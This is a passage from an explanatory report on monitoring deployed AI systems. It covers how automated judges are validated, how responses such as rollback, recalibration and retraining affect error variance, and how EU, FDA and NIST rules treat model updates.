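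Fixed cases cannot show how well the judge handles new kinds of output. Suppose the note-writing software starts to omit instructions about when to seek emergency care, and the judge overlooks omissions. Its scores on both the fixed cases and the new notes stay the same while the notes get worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review randomly chosen new cases without seeing the judge's verdict. Fixed cases can also exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially chosen cases. On ordinary cases it was stricter by only 0.11, which could be due to chance.

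Comparing the judge's grades with people's grades on both the fixed and the fresh cases helps to find the cause of a change. If the grades start to differ on the fixed cases, the judge has changed. If they differ only on the fresh cases, the system is probably now producing kinds of output that the judge grades badly. If they match as well as before on both sets but scores are falling, the system has got worse or its cases have become harder.

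### What each response does to the spread

When the cause is a broken data feed or a bug in the serving system, fixing the fault is the best response. Other causes allow more than one response, and these responses affect error variance differently.

| Response | Effect on error variance | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Removes what the update added on current data | The environment's effect and any flaws the update had fixed |
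| Recalibration | None with one constant; separate corrections remove differences between groups | Scatter within groups |
| Wider intervals | None | The same errors, with a better warning |
| Routing to people | Replaces the model's variance on those cases with people's | Hard cases that nobody recognizes |
| Retraining | Can remove the effect of concept drift but adds a new random deviation | Noise in the outcomes |

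In the four-way comparison, rollback cannot restore the original variance of 4.0 and leaves it at 5.0. Rollback is usually fast, and evidence about the old version becomes relevant again, at least for conditions like those in which the operator collected it. But users who have adapted to the new version have to adjust again. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting rollback criteria in advance and applying them when clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores have improved.

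Recalibration depends on knowing which group each case belongs to. In an earlier example, the correct answers rose by 2 for half the cases and fell by 2 for the other half, which added 4 to the variance. Adding one constant to every output would not help because the mean error was already zero, but correcting each half separately would remove the added variance. Corrections are harder to estimate for small groups. If the errors within a group have a variance of 4, a correction estimated from 20 cases has a variance of 4/20 = 0.2. The correction makes the forecasts worse on average if the true offset is less than about 0.45, the square root of 0.2.

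Wider intervals reflect an increase in spread but don't reduce it. When the variance rises from 4.0 to 7.0, an interval of two standard deviations grows from ±4 to ±5.3. Widening the intervals is the right response when the outcomes themselves have become noisier, because no model could then forecast them as precisely as before.

Routing cases to people helps most when a few recognizable cases cause most of the variance. In the earlier example, hard cases made up 20% of the traffic and had a variance of 16, so the overall variance was 4.0. If people handle all the hard cases with a variance of 4, the total falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the operator can recognize only half of the hard cases, the total falls to 2.8. The shift that raised the share of hard cases from 5% to 20% also quadrupled the work for people. Reviewers can also copy the system's mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues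 cite a study of mammograms in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. This is a reason to have reviewers answer before they see the system's output.

### Retraining at every alarm

Retraining in response to every alarm can create the variation it is meant to remove. In the earlier chart of 25 delivery forecasts a day, the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the limits for the daily average are ±1.2 minutes. Suppose the average reaches +1.3 one day by chance, and the operator refits the model so that the errors from that day average zero. The refit lowers every forecast by 1.3 minutes, which gives previously unbiased forecasts a bias of −1.3 and raises the mean squared error from 4 to about 5.7. Each of the following days then has a 60% chance of a new alarm.

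If the operator again refits the model to a single day, the next offset has a standard deviation of about 0.4 minutes. An offset of 0.4 minutes puts one of the limits only two standard deviations away, so alarms come about once in 44 days instead of once in 370. Every alarm leads to another refit and another random offset. Over many versions the offsets roughly cancel out, so the average error looks fine even though the errors have become more scattered.

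The extreme case is to adjust the forecast after every error. If outcomes vary independently around a fixed mean with variance σ², the best constant forecast has an error variance of σ². An operator who shifts the forecast by the full last error is forecasting that the next outcome will equal the last one, so the new error is the difference between two independent outcomes and has variance 2σ². The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel and moving the funnel after each miss.

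Retraining during a turbulent period has a similar drawback. If a model predicts the average of the last 50 outcomes, its predictions have a variance of 4/50 = 0.08 when the outcomes have a variance of 4, and 16/50 = 0.32 when the outcomes have a variance of 16. Retraining cannot make the outcomes less variable, and the retrained model keeps the larger error after the turbulent period ends.

An operator can avoid most of this by checking whether an alarm persists in later cases, retraining on a long enough period, and releasing the new version only if it beats the current one on recent cases that neither was trained on. These checks still let the operator respond to real concept drift, but they delay the response.

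### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains how the Act treats updates to these systems. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the requirements. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. Providers must also run a "post-market monitoring system" that collects and analyses data on performance and risks in real use.

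Many updates stay below this threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley note that retraining, recalibration and shifts in performance between groups may need no new assessment but can still change how users should interpret the outputs. The Llama update described earlier, for example, barely changed accuracy but reversed many individual answers. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes that exceed set thresholds, because announcing every change would overwhelm them.

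Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers of older systems a reason to avoid large updates.

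The details of monitoring are also unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says providers will not have to follow the template.

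In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize updates to medical AI in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes which changes the maker expects to make and how it will develop, test and control them. Once the plan is authorized, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards and for test data kept separate from development, but sets no thresholds for validating automated judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests retesting modified generative devices on benchmarks and asks how to evaluate an AI that supervises another.

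The 9% figure from Dolin and colleagues, cited earlier, suggests that few makers plan for what happens after release. It is the share of FDA-registered AI health tools with a surveillance plan, so it does not show how many companies monitor their products without one, or how well companies carry out the plans they have.

The FDA's public reports of device problems cannot fill this gap. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports, and the location was missing from all of them. The database also does not record how often people used each device. Without dates and usage figures, nobody can calculate a failure rate or compare it between periods or hospitals.

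The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in monitoring, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants wanted guidance on how to set a baseline for normal performance and how large a deviation should trigger action. They had trouble detecting drift, finding reliable correct answers and paying for long-term tracking. They also said that too little research examines how people and AI systems influence each other over time, and that it is often unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. One participant said that measuring uncertainty in monitoring was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The report imposes no requirements.

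None of these rules limits error variance or requires companies to report it. The AI Act comes closest. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, though the Act does not define consistency as a number. The Act also requires technical documentation to cover accuracy both overall and for specific groups of people. Accuracy by group shows how group averages differ, but not how errors vary within a group or from day to day.

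Such a number could be added to existing documents, such as a monitoring plan or a change control plan. The plan could, for example, apply the earlier specification for blood pressure (within 5 mmHg, 95% of the time) to every hospital and every month. An update that spread the errors more widely could then fail the plan's test even if the average error stayed the same.
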